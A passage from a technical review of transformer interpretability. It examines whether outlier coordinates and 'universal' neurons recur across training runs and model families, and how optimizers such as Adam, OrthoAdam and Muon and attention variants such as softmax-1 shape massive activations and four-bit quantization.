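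Mixtral's second coordinate, 3398, fits this account less well, because Sun and colleagues report only 2070 as the shared coordinate. It may have grown during Mixtral's further training. The shared number is evidence about where Mixtral's weights came from, not about what 2070 represents, because a coordinate with no meaning would be inherited just as reliably as one that carried a concept.

Matching outliers has two weaknesses as a general test of ancestry. First, a developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could relabel the coordinates, which would remove the match without changing the model's outputs. Pruning some coordinates would also renumber the rest. Second, a missing match doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. The third run by Puccetti and colleagues had the same starting weights as the other two but shared no outlier with them. The neuron-matching tests by Zhu and colleagues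 compare far more units. Outlier coordinates are better suited to a quick first check, because finding them takes only a few passages of text.

### The same coordinate in every layer

Researchers also describe a coordinate as recurring when it stands out in many layers of *one* model. Dewage and colleagues report the most detailed results of this kind. In LLaMA2-7B, coordinate 2533 stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers, the key matrices of 12, the value matrix of one and the output matrices of 13. Coordinate 1512 stands out in the output matrices of all 32 layers but in only three query matrices and two key matrices, so attention blocks write to it strongly but few read from it strongly.

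(The "spectral outliers" in the paper's title are something else. They are singular values of the attention matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along particular directions, and they don't correspond to single coordinates.)

Chance can't explain why coordinate 2533 persists across layers. If column lengths followed a bell curve, an average of about 0.13 of the 4,096 coordinates would pass the four-standard-deviation threshold in a given matrix, and the same coordinate would almost never pass in 32 layers. But all the layers share one residual stream, so anything that makes the coordinate unusual early in the network also affects later layers. Its persistence across layers therefore doesn't predict that it will recur in another training run.

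Dewage and colleagues suggest that the persistent coordinates are privileged channels through which layers communicate. Their ablations don't test this directly, because they removed singular values or large individual weights, not individual hidden coordinates. The weights alone can also be misleading, because the model multiplies each coordinate by its normalization gain before an attention block reads it. Large query weights may therefore only make up for a small gain.

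Still, their results let us compare three generations of LLaMA, all with width 4,096 and 32 layers. Coordinate 3840 stands out in the output matrices of all 32 layers in LLaMA-1-7B, and coordinate 1512 does in LLaMA2-7B. In LLaMA3-8B, coordinate 4055 stands out in the output matrices of 30 layers and in no query, key or value matrix. The same pattern appears in BERT-base, with coordinate 308 in 8 of 12 layers, and in RoBERTa-base, with coordinate 588 in all 12. Each model seems to have a coordinate that most of its attention blocks write to strongly, but its number is different in each model.

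This looks like the same role recurring at different coordinate numbers, as the third view predicts. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has shown that the coordinates do the same thing in each model. Besides their starting weights, the LLaMA generations differ in other ways, including their training data and, in LLaMA3, the design of the attention blocks.

### How to test it directly

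A better test would use models that differ only in their random seed. Three suitable sets exist: MultiBERTs, the five GPT-2 seeds in which Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons, and PolyPythias, a collection that includes nine seeds of each of several Pythia sizes. None of the studies above compares special coordinates across such a set, and Puccetti and colleagues used only one of the MultiBERTs seeds. (The term "outlier" can cause confusion here. In work on PolyPythias, it refers to a training run that became unstable, not to a coordinate.)

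The researchers would first fix the rule for choosing coordinates, ideally so that every model contributes the same small number. For massive activations, they could take the two largest coordinates at the first token in a middle layer, averaged over the same texts. A threshold would be riskier because it can select enough coordinates for some to match by chance. In the pretrained Pythia-160M, 35 of the 768 coordinates pass the variance test of Rudman and colleagues, and two random sets of that size would share 1.6 coordinates on average.

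Next, they would count the matches across all 36 pairs of the nine seeds. With two special coordinates per model, about 0.14 matches would be expected by chance for Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 coordinates, and there would be about a 1% chance of two or more. For Pythia-14M, which has 128 coordinates, about one match would be expected by chance, so the larger models make a better test. If each pair of seeds had even a one in four chance of sharing a coordinate, they should find about nine matches, far more than expected by chance for either model.

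The test also needs a positive control to show that the method finds matches when they exist. This could be fine-tuned copies of one model, or runs that start from the same weights but see the data in a different order. Comparing those runs with fully separate ones would show how much the starting weights determine which coordinates a model uses. If separate runs did match, the researchers should check which coordinate numbers they shared, since a fixed positional encoding, or another part of the architecture that treats coordinates unequally, could favour certain coordinates in every seed.

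If the numbers didn't match, researchers could use the same models to test whether the special coordinates had counterparts at other numbers. For massive activations, correlation would be too weak a test, because any two coordinates that spike at the first token and stay small elsewhere will correlate almost perfectly, even if the models use them differently. They would have to disable each coordinate and check whether the same attention heads lost their attention sinks.

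## How many neurons have a counterpart in another training run?

Special coordinates don't seem to have the same index in separate training runs more often than chance predicts. A unit in one run could still have a counterpart at a different index in another. Researchers have mostly looked for such counterparts among MLP neurons, the units inside feed-forward blocks, so their results may not apply to hidden coordinates.

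### Correlating every pair of neurons

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues first measured how many neurons in a language model recur across training runs. They compared five versions of GPT-2 medium, called a to e, which had the same design and training text but different random seeds. They chose this setup because it makes matches more likely. If few neurons recur when only the seed changes, even fewer should recur between models that also differ in other ways.

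They ran all five models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. For neuron i in model a and neuron j in another model, they computed the Pearson correlation:

ρ(i, j) = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

Here v is a neuron's activation, μ is its average and σ is its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means the two activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relation. For each neuron in model a, the researchers kept only the highest correlation in each of the other four models. The best match could have any index and be in any layer, though it tended to be at a similar depth.

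GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so there are almost 10 billion pairs of neurons to compare between two copies. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so the team kept running sums and computed the correlations from them at the end.

### Subtracting a rotated baseline

The best of 98,304 correlations can be high even when a neuron has no counterpart. Suppose most neurons in a layer respond slightly to a token's position in the text. A neuron that tracks position would then correlate well with almost any mixture of that layer's neurons, even if no single neuron there had the same function.

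To measure this effect, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which acts as an approximate rotation. Each unit of the rotated layer is a random mixture of all the layer's neurons. The layer as a whole holds the same information, but its original axes are gone. The researchers then found the best match among these mixtures and subtracted it:

excess correlation of i = average over models m of [max ρ(i, j in m) − max ρ(i, j in rotated m)]

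Here is an invented example for one neuron in model a:

| Other model | Best match | Best match after rotation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| c | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| d | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| e | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The neuron's excess correlation is the average of the last column, 0.59. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeds 0.5, so this neuron passes. A second neuron might have the same average best match, 0.80, but a rotated baseline of 0.45. Its excess would be only 0.35, and it would fail. A neuron passes only if individual neurons in the other runs match it much better than random mixtures do.

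Because the formula averages across models, a neuron could pass without having a counterpart in every model. For example, a neuron with excesses of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0 would pass with an average of 0.525. This seems to be rare, since the correlations of universal neurons differed by only 0.105 on average between the best-matching model and the worst.

### How many pass, and at what threshold

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed. That is 1.27%, although the paper prints 1.23%. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have 36,864 neurons each, of which 1.26% (about 460) passed in Pythia-160M and 4.16% (about 1,530) in GPT-2 small.

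These percentages depend on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled place to put it. A later study shows how much the choice matters. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied nearly the same test to five seeds of GPT-2 small at three points in training, with three thresholds. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed:

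| Training step | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the count, and raising it to 0.6 more than halves it. "One to five percent" is therefore the share of neurons with a *close* counterpart, by one definition of close. Many more have a looser one. (The 5.71% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%. Nandan and colleagues counted matches separately for each pair of models instead of averaging over four, and they used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million.)

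The higher share in GPT-2 small is harder to explain. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 small and less than a third of its share. The two models differ in training text, position encoding and use of dropout, among other things.

Duplicates may account for some of the gap. GPT-2 small contains more neurons with similar weights, and the test allows several neurons in model a to match the same neuron in model b. If one model has four neurons for the word "on" and another has one, all four can count as having a counterpart.

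### What the matched neurons respond to

Universal neurons are off most of the time and occasionally very active, as a detector for one specific thing would be. The inputs to most other neurons roughly follow a bell curve. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training penalized large weights in these models, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful.

Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of these neurons into families. The most common kind responds to a particular word or word fragment. Eighteen of the 26 letters each have a universal neuron that responds to the letter on its own and, less strongly, to tokens that start with it. Other universal neurons respond to plurals, negation, medical text, places in Canada or Japan, or a comma in the previous token.

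Some universal neurons are easier to understand by their effects. One raises the model's scores for whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Another writes a large vector that favours almost no word over any other. The final normalization then shrinks everything else in the residual stream, which makes the prediction less certain. Others make an attention head attend more to the first token. This largely switches the head off, because the first token contributes little to the head's output. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, its contribution is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens.

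The neurons for Canada and medical text are what the first view predicts, because they respond to concepts in the training data. But the same test also picks out neurons that respond only to a token's position in the text, regardless of the token. The researchers also mention 105 neurons for the start-of-text token, though they left that token out when they computed correlations and don't explain which tokens produced these neurons' matches. Since neurons that track position or special tokens recur across seeds along with neurons for concepts, a counterpart in another run doesn't show which kind a neuron is.

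The duplicates also complicate the idea of an anchor, because if several neurons respond to the same word, disabling one may not remove the word from the model. Few of these neurons are exact copies, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they may differ on rarer inputs or make independent errors that average out.

They conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. They still recommend looking for universal neurons, because neurons that recur are unusually easy to interpret. I think both points are right. Recurrence is useful for deciding what to study first, but studying only the neurons that recur would miss about 99% of those in GPT-2 medium.

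### When counterparts appear and what removing them costs

Nandan and colleagues compared checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. At the 0.5 threshold, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% at the first checkpoint to 5.71% at the last, so most of the final share was already there at the first. Because the study has no earlier checkpoint, we can't tell whether these neurons formed at step 1,000 or step 90,000.

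Nandan and colleagues also measured persistence, the probability that a neuron universal at one checkpoint is still universal at a later one. Persistence was over 80% between checkpoints and over 90% in the last two layers. The middle layers were less stable. If universality were reassigned at random each time, about 5% of universal neurons would persist.

This result and Wilam's seemingly opposite finding, that only 14% of the early carriers of a typical Python construct were still carriers at the end of training, can both be right because they measure different things. Wilam asked whether a neuron remained among the top 5% for one construct. In the GPT-2 study, a neuron persists if it has a close counterpart at both checkpoints, even if the counterpart or what the neuron responds to has changed.

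Nandan and colleagues then disabled the universal neurons by setting their outputs to zero. The model's predictions shifted substantially and its loss rose, while disabling non-universal neurons changed very little. The researchers conclude that the universal neurons, about 5% of the total, are core components of what the model has learned.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the control group is unclear. The paper reports the effect of ablating "all" non-universal neurons. If that is literally true, removing about 95% of the neurons in every feed-forward block barely affected the model, which is very hard to believe. The control was more likely a smaller sample, but the paper doesn't report its size or how the researchers drew it. Unless both groups had the same number of neurons in each layer, we can't compare their effects.

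Removing an equal number of non-universal neurons would still not be a sufficient control, because universal neurons have larger weights. Removing them takes more out of the residual stream, whether or not they have counterparts in other models. A better control would be to remove non-universal neurons with similar weights from the same layers.

The damage also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's output. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations were needed only as constants, and some universal neurons might also supply a constant that later layers depend on. Replacing each neuron's output with its average would show how much of the damage comes from losing information.

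This matters most for the first layer, where zeroing the universal neurons did far more damage than in any deeper layer. The neurons for single words may be concentrated in the first two layers, where they add detail to the token embedding that all later layers use. Alternatively, the first layer may supply a constant. Zeroing the neurons can't show which explanation is correct.

### Matching neurons across model families

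Gurnee and colleagues compared only models of the same design, partly because different families split text into tokens differently, so there is no common list of tokens on which to compare activations. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found a way around this and matched neurons between four families: Pythia, GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The models range from about 100 million to about 30 billion parameters.

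Their solution is to cut the text only where both models cut it. Suppose one model splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", while another splits it into "unbeliev" and "able". Both have a boundary after the eighth letter and at the end, so the shared pieces are "unbeliev" and "able". The first model has two activations for "unbeliev", one for each of its tokens, and the method averages them. Each neuron in either model then has one value per shared piece. (The method works with bytes instead of letters, so it also handles other scripts.)

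Neurons can be correlated across models of different widths, because a correlation compares two neurons' lists of activations, with one value for each piece of text. Dravid and colleagues compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, using about 10 million tokens. For each pair of the largest models, this took eight GPUs about a day.

Two neurons from different models are called Rosetta Neurons if each is the other's best match. Each neuron can belong to only one pair, so duplicates don't inflate the count. If one model has four neurons for "on" and the other has one, the method records a single match. But the rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons that correlate at only 0.3 count as a match if neither has a better partner. The counts therefore can't be compared with the 1–5% from GPT-2.

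Without a minimum correlation, some matches will be accidental, so Dravid and colleagues ran two checks. First, they matched untrained networks and found few pairs, and the number did not grow consistently with network size. Then they matched trained models after shuffling the positions in one model's activations, so the correlations compared responses to different text. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, regardless of model size.

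The real matches therefore depend on the two models responding to the same text. However, neither check rotates a layer, so a neuron that correlates with a partner in the other model might correlate just as well with a random mixture of neurons from the partner's layer. The mutual-match rule would not reveal this. Adding the rotated baseline from the GPT-2 study would show whether individual neurons match better than such mixtures, and by how much.

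### Why larger models share a smaller fraction

The number of matches R grew with the number of neurons N according to a power law:

R = cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

When a pair of models has ten times as many neurons, it has three to five times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only neurons in one family that had matches in two others. This supports Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that universal neurons make up a smaller share of larger models, but it can't explain the gap between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

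Matched neurons were more specific in larger models. In Pythia, for example, code and mathematics made up a larger share of the texts that activated them most. All Pythia sizes were trained on the same text, so the larger models' training data didn't contain more code. Unmatched neurons showed no such shift.

One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B is close to an anchor for a concept, at least for reading. The researchers picked it because its strongest responses in the Pile were to JavaScript. They then used it to search a collection of functions in six programming languages, about 6% of which was JavaScript. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and selected from the top until they had as much text as there was JavaScript in the collection. The selection was almost entirely JavaScript, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of selected items that are correct with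 the share of correct items that are selected, and 1 is perfect.) An unmatched neuron from the same layer, which had also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06.

This is much better than the single hidden coordinates that Nalagatla and colleagues found, and the neuron has a counterpart in OPT, another model family. But the result is for one neuron, which the researchers chose as the most active of the JavaScript candidates, and one comparison neuron can't show that unmatched neurons are generally worse. They also didn't test whether removing the neuron made Pythia worse at JavaScript, so the result covers only half of the definition of an anchor.

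Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with a mathematical model in which features compete for neurons. They rank the features by how much each would help the network predict, and assume that the importance of feature r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. The network has more features than neurons, so most neurons have to mix several. A feature's isolation, s, is the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. The network has a total isolation budget proportional to N, and the benefit of isolating a feature further shrinks as the feature gets cleaner. The best way to spend the budget is

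s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 for all other features

where the cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). If the other contents of the two neurons are unrelated, a feature with isolation s in both models gives a correlation of s/(1 + s).

With β = 2 and r₀ = 1,000, feature 100 has an isolation of 99, so its neurons in the two models correlate at 0.99. Feature 500 has an isolation of 3 and a correlation of 0.75. Feature 900 has an isolation of 0.23 and a correlation of 0.19, which is too low to find reliably. With four times as many neurons, r₀ doubles to 2,000. Twice as many features reach a correlation of 0.75, but they make up half as large a share of the neurons.

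This account would explain why the matched neurons are easy to interpret, and why larger models also have matched neurons for rarer subjects such as code. It also fits the first view, since the features that matter most for prediction get their own neurons in every run. However, the account depends on the assumption that different models rank the same features in roughly the same order, so it can't be evidence that they do. A feature can also be important without being a concept. For example, a feature that marks the start of a text will get its own neuron if it helps prediction enough.

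The account also leaves out the training method, which seems to matter in at least one case. Dravid and colleagues found the same power law in several families of image models but not in DINOv3, where the number of matches didn't rise steadily with model size. DINOv3's developers added a constraint that keeps the network's internal representations similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons.

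### Why the result doesn't carry over to hidden coordinates

Both sets of studies match neurons by their responses, regardless of their index, so they are evidence of counterpart recurrence but not of index recurrence. Can we infer that hidden coordinates have counterparts too?

The rotation argument shows that we can't infer matching hidden coordinates from matching neurons. Suppose we have two seeds of GPT-2, and we rotate the residual stream of the second and correct its matrices to match. Each neuron's activation on every token is unchanged, so its correlations with neurons in the first seed are too, and the neuron studies would give the same results as before. But each hidden coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones, so any close matches between coordinates will almost certainly have disappeared.

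There are also reasons to expect fewer counterparts among hidden coordinates than among neurons. The nonlinearity gives neurons natural axes, while hidden coordinates have only the weaker preference for particular axes that Adam seems to create. GPT-2 medium has 96 neurons for every hidden coordinate, so each coordinate probably has to carry parts of many features. In the model of Dravid and colleagues, this mixing lowers isolation and makes a match harder to find.

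The closest published test on hidden coordinates supports this expectation. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and several other language models. They use "neuron" to mean an entry of a layer's hidden-state vector, which in a transformer is a hidden coordinate. For each neuron in one layer, they found the most correlated neuron in another layer, then averaged these correlations over all the neurons in the first of the two layers. When a model split a word into several tokens, they used the last token's vector.

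Layers had many similar entries within a model but few across models. The similarity within a transformer is unsurprising, because each layer adds its output to the same stream. Across models, the whole vectors were much more alike than their individual entries. Wu and colleagues could often predict an entry in one model well from a weighted sum of all the entries in another model's layer. Information held in a single coordinate of one model therefore tends to lie along a direction in another, as the third view predicts.

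The study does not rule out a few real counterparts. If 1% of the entries had a best-match correlation of 0.9 and the rest had 0.1, the average would be 0.108, which looks like no match. Wu and colleagues also averaged only the best-matched entries and noticed no major differences. But their models differ in training text, objective and design as well as in seed, and they had no rotated baseline, so we don't know what correlation to expect if the axes were arbitrary.

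### The same test for hidden coordinates

The five GPT-2 medium models would be a good place to start, because the result could be set beside the 1.27% for neurons. For each coordinate in model a, researchers would find the most correlated coordinate in each of the other models at the same layer, and subtract the best match after a random rotation of that model's stream:

excess of i = average over m of [max |ρ(h_i, j in m)| − max |ρ(h_i, j in Q·m)|]

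Here h_i is the value of coordinate i, and Q is a random rotation of all 1,024 coordinates. With 1,024 coordinates, the correlations for one layer form a table of about a million entries, about ten thousand times smaller than the table for neurons.

The added bars, which drop the sign of the correlation, are necessary because reversing the sign of one coordinate throughout a model doesn't affect its outputs. This reversal is a special case of the edit in the rotation argument. A coordinate that marks French text might therefore have high values on it in one seed and low values in another. A neuron's sign can't be reversed this way because its nonlinearity treats positive and negative inputs differently.

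The researchers should leave out the first token and any others with massive activations, because shared spikes would make unrelated coordinates correlate.

A coordinate should also keep the same counterpart at every layer, because all layers share one residual stream. If coordinate 40 matches coordinate 700 at layer 5 and coordinate 12 at layer 20, the match is doubtful. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, built this requirement into a method for averaging the weights of separately trained BERT models. They first reorder the second model's units to line up with the first's. They can reorder the neurons of each feed-forward block separately, but the residual connections require a single reordering of the hidden coordinates for the entire model.

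This reordering is the one-to-one pairing of coordinates with the highest total correlation. Suppose coordinate 1 in the first model correlates at 0.9 with coordinate 1 in the second and at 0.8 with coordinate 2, while coordinate 2 in the first model correlates at 0.7 and 0.1 with those same two coordinates. Pairing 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Pairing 1 with 2 and 2 with 1 gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so the method chooses that pairing even though it does not include the highest single correlation.

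Verma and Elbayad found that models merged in this way had a lower loss than models merged by simple averaging. This suggests that models trained from different seeds contain units that correspond at least partly. The result doesn't show how many hidden coordinates have counterparts, because the method also aligns neurons and attention heads, and because one-to-one pairing gives every coordinate a partner, however poor the match. The excess correlation would show which pairs are real.

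A single rotation is a noisy baseline, so the researchers should draw many, perhaps 100. If the other model's original axes are no different from random ones, a coordinate's best match among them has a 1 in 101 chance of being closer than its best match in every one of the 100 rotations. About ten of the 1,024 coordinates would pass this test by chance in any one comparison. Requiring the same coordinate to pass against all four other models would remove nearly all of these chance results.

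Two checks would show whether the test works. The first would compare a model with a copy that has its coordinates shuffled and some of their signs reversed. Every coordinate should have a perfect counterpart. The second would compare the model with a rotated copy. The neuron test would still match every neuron, but the excess correlations of the hidden coordinates should be no higher than for other random rotations.

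## Do special coordinates survive a change of optimizer or attention?

We can't tell by comparing ordinary training runs whether the text or the training method creates special coordinates, because the runs usually share both. A better test is to keep the text, change the method and see which coordinates are still special. If a coordinate stops being special and the model predicts text as well as before, the data did not require it to be special. Performance matters here because a worse model may have failed to learn whatever the coordinate held.

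Changing the optimizer can show that a special coordinate depends on it, but a coordinate that stays special could still be a product of the attention formula or another part of the design that nobody changed.

### Gradient descent instead of Adam

Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam causes special coordinates, but they didn't train a model without it. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories with Adam, the kurtosis in a middle layer climbs above 100 during training. When the same model is trained using gradient descent with momentum, the kurtosis stays at about 3, the value for arbitrary axes. (Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average, which doesn't depend on the axes.) Gradient descent reaches the same loss as Adam but needs about 16 times as many steps. The kurtosis measurements come from the last token of a short sentence, so they wouldn't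 reveal a massive activation at the first token.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made a similar comparison with 130-million-parameter models of the GPT-2 design. All the models in this table also had a modified softmax, explained below, and a single shared normalization gain:

| Optimizer | Steps | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
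| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 40,000 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, as Adam does, but doesn't average the gradient itself. Kaul and colleagues attribute the high kurtosis to both of Adam's running averages. The division seems to be the main cause, since in their results RMSProp still gave a kurtosis of 70.5 and momentum alone gave only 5.0.

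Gradient descent with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam here, but it also trained for eight times as many steps. In a longer run of 320,000 steps, Adam reached 22.7. The data may therefore still require special coordinates for a model to get from 25.3 to 22.7. Testing this would require an optimizer that learns as well as Adam without favoring the model's axes.

### Adam on random axes

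OrthoAdam, the last optimizer in the table, is Kaul and colleagues' attempt at this. It draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each set of weights and keeps it for the whole run. At every step, it rotates the gradient g to Qg, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back with Qᵀ. The model doesn't change. Adam still favors some axes, but they are random and differ between sets of weights, so the optimizer doesn't push the layers toward the same hidden coordinate.

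The modified softmax, which they call softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

weight_j = exp(s_j) / (1 + Σ_k exp(s_k))

The weights can now sum to less than one, so a head with nothing to contribute can give every token a low score and produce almost no output. Kaul and colleagues trained the 130-million-parameter model for 320,000 steps with each combination of softmax and optimizer. The last column gives the share of cases in which a head's attention was highest on the first token:

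| Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 | 52.7% |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2.4% |
| Standard | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42.4% |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 1.9% |

Softmax-1 removes the attention sink and much of the first token's excess activation, but it does not remove the outliers on other tokens. OrthoAdam removes most of those outliers but has little effect on the first token. This supports distinguishing outlier dimensions from massive activations.

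With both changes, perplexity is about the same as in the ordinary model. This also holds for larger models. At 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes reduced the first token's kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1 and the other tokens' from 351.9 to 3.0, with no loss of performance. So at these sizes, a model can learn as much from the text without any coordinate standing out.

The separation is less clean than the table suggests. In a 130-million-parameter model of the Llama2 design, OrthoAdam alone barely changed the other tokens' kurtosis, which was 169.5 compared with 170.0 under Adam. Only combining OrthoAdam with softmax-1 lowered it substantially, to 6.9. Restoring a separate normalization gain for each coordinate brought the outliers back. In the shorter GPT-2 runs with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, the kurtosis was 3.0 with one shared gain but 380.9 with separate gains, higher than under Adam.

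Giving each coordinate its own gain distinguishes the coordinate axes under any optimizer. Elhage and colleagues found that outliers persist with a single shared gain when the model is trained with Adam. Together, these results suggest that either Adam or separate gains can produce special coordinates, so removing one leaves the other cause in place.

### Four-bit storage

The goal of much of this research is to quantize models, which means storing their numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 levels. If one value is 1,000 times as large as the rest, the levels have to cover that whole range, so most of the ordinary values round to the same level.

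Kaul and colleagues measured how storing a model's weights in four bits changed its perplexity. Their 350-million-parameter model trained with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam went from 16.3 to 17.1, while their model of the same size trained on the same text with ordinary softmax and Adam went from 16.4 to 118,507. OpenAI's published GPT2-Medium, which is about the same size, went from 28.8 to 2,435, but it is a less fair comparison because it was trained on different text.

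A model that tolerates four-bit storage may still have outliers. The ordinary Llama2-design model had a first-token kurtosis of 435, yet it only went from 17.4 to 21.5 when stored in four bits.

### Adam without normalization

Adam's preference for the axes doesn't always lead to large outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) kept AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but removed the normalization layers. Models usually train badly without these layers, so the researchers compensated by shrinking what each block adds to the residual stream and normalizing the queries and keys inside attention to stop heads from putting all their weight on one token.

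The redesigned model matched the ordinary one at every size they compared. Perplexity was 18.9 instead of 19.1 at 100 million parameters, 16.2 for both at 320 million and 13.9 for both at 1.2 billion. Peak kurtosis was lower, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, although it still crept up during training to about 20. (Their kurtosis is calculated from each coordinate's typical size over many tokens. It ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to the width of the stream, when one coordinate holds everything.)

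Changing only the type of normalization didn't remove the outliers. They appeared with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version with no learned gains, which had the highest kurtosis of the three. Normalization therefore seems to contribute to outliers even when it treats all coordinates alike. This may be because it lets a coordinate grow without limit, since the next block receives only the vector's proportions.

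He and colleagues also tried SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in axes calculated from earlier gradients. They report that optimizers of this kind reduce outliers without slowing training. In a 125-million-parameter model, SOAP and the redesigned blocks together gave fewer outliers and a perplexity of 14.71, better than the 16.00 of the ordinary model with Adam. Storing weights and activations in eight bits raised perplexity to 14.87 in the first model and 63.4 in the second.

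### Muon

The largest model in the OrthoAdam experiments has 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest in He and colleagues' experiments has 7 billion. Muon, a newer optimizer, could extend the test to much larger models because developers already use it at that scale. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, was trained with a version of Muon called MuonClip.

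Muon updates a whole weight matrix W at once. It keeps a running sum M of the gradients and makes the step

W ← W − η · NS(M)

where NS is a procedure that makes all the stretching factors (singular values) of M roughly equal. If we rotate M, the result rotates in the same way, so NS(QM) = Q · NS(M). Muon itself therefore has no preference for one set of axes over another, unlike Adam.

Muon probably weakens the preference for single coordinates but may not remove it, so models trained with Muon could still have outlier dimensions. Developers usually train the embeddings and biases with Adam, and the embeddings feed directly into the residual stream. Using a separate normalization gain for each coordinate would also distinguish the coordinates from one another, as it did with OrthoAdam.

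The evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares the activations of models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two and about equal on two. Fine-tuning usually preserves the outliers a model already has, so these results provide little evidence about whether a model trained from scratch with Muon would develop them.

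Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, would allow a better test. Its developers trained it with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens and released checkpoints from throughout the run (*MuonAll*, 2025). Researchers could measure the kurtosis at each checkpoint, but a fair comparison would also need the same model trained with Adam.

### Giving attention somewhere else to go

Sun and colleagues changed the attention formula and kept the optimizer. They trained three small GPT-2 models for 50,000 steps each. One was the standard model. Another began every text with an extra learned token that could serve as the attention sink. In the last, every attention head had its own learned key k′ and value v′, which it could attend to as if they belonged to one more token:

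output = softmax(q · [K, k′] / √d) applied to [V, v′]

All three models reached the same validation score, 3.04. The paper calls this perplexity, but it must be the loss, because a perplexity of 3.04 would be far too good for GPT-2. The standard model and the one with the extra token both developed massive activations. The model with learned keys and values did not, although its largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer.

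The extra token probably failed because it passes through the residual stream like any other token, so a huge value is still the easy way for heads to distinguish it. The learned keys and values bypass the stream, so heads can use them without a huge value.

Three other changes to the attention formula failed to prevent massive activations, which appeared in all three models. The first set k′ and v′ to zero, which is equivalent to softmax-1 because a score of zero adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. The second added a learned entry to the queries and keys. The third added a learned constant to each head's output.

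Sun and colleagues don't explain why, but their measurements on LLaMA2-7B suggest an answer. The tokens with massive activations contribute nearly the same vector to a head's output wherever the head attends to them, so the head uses them to add a constant. Of the versions Sun and colleagues tried, only the learned key and value can both supply that constant and absorb surplus attention. A zero value absorbs the attention without supplying the constant, and a constant added directly to the output doesn't absorb the attention.

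This failure is compatible with the success that Kaul and colleagues report for softmax-1, because they counted attention sinks, whereas Sun and colleagues looked for large values. In Kaul's 130-million-parameter model trained with Adam, softmax-1 nearly eliminated the sink, but the average largest value at the first token only fell from 7,018 to 1,134, still well above Sun's threshold of 100. The other tokens had almost the same maximum, 968, so most of the remainder was probably not specific to the first token. It looks more like the outlier dimensions that OrthoAdam removes.

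### Gated attention

A gate is another way to let a head do nothing. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple version, in which x is the token's normalized vector and W_h is a learned set of weights for head h:

gate_h = sigmoid(x · W_h)

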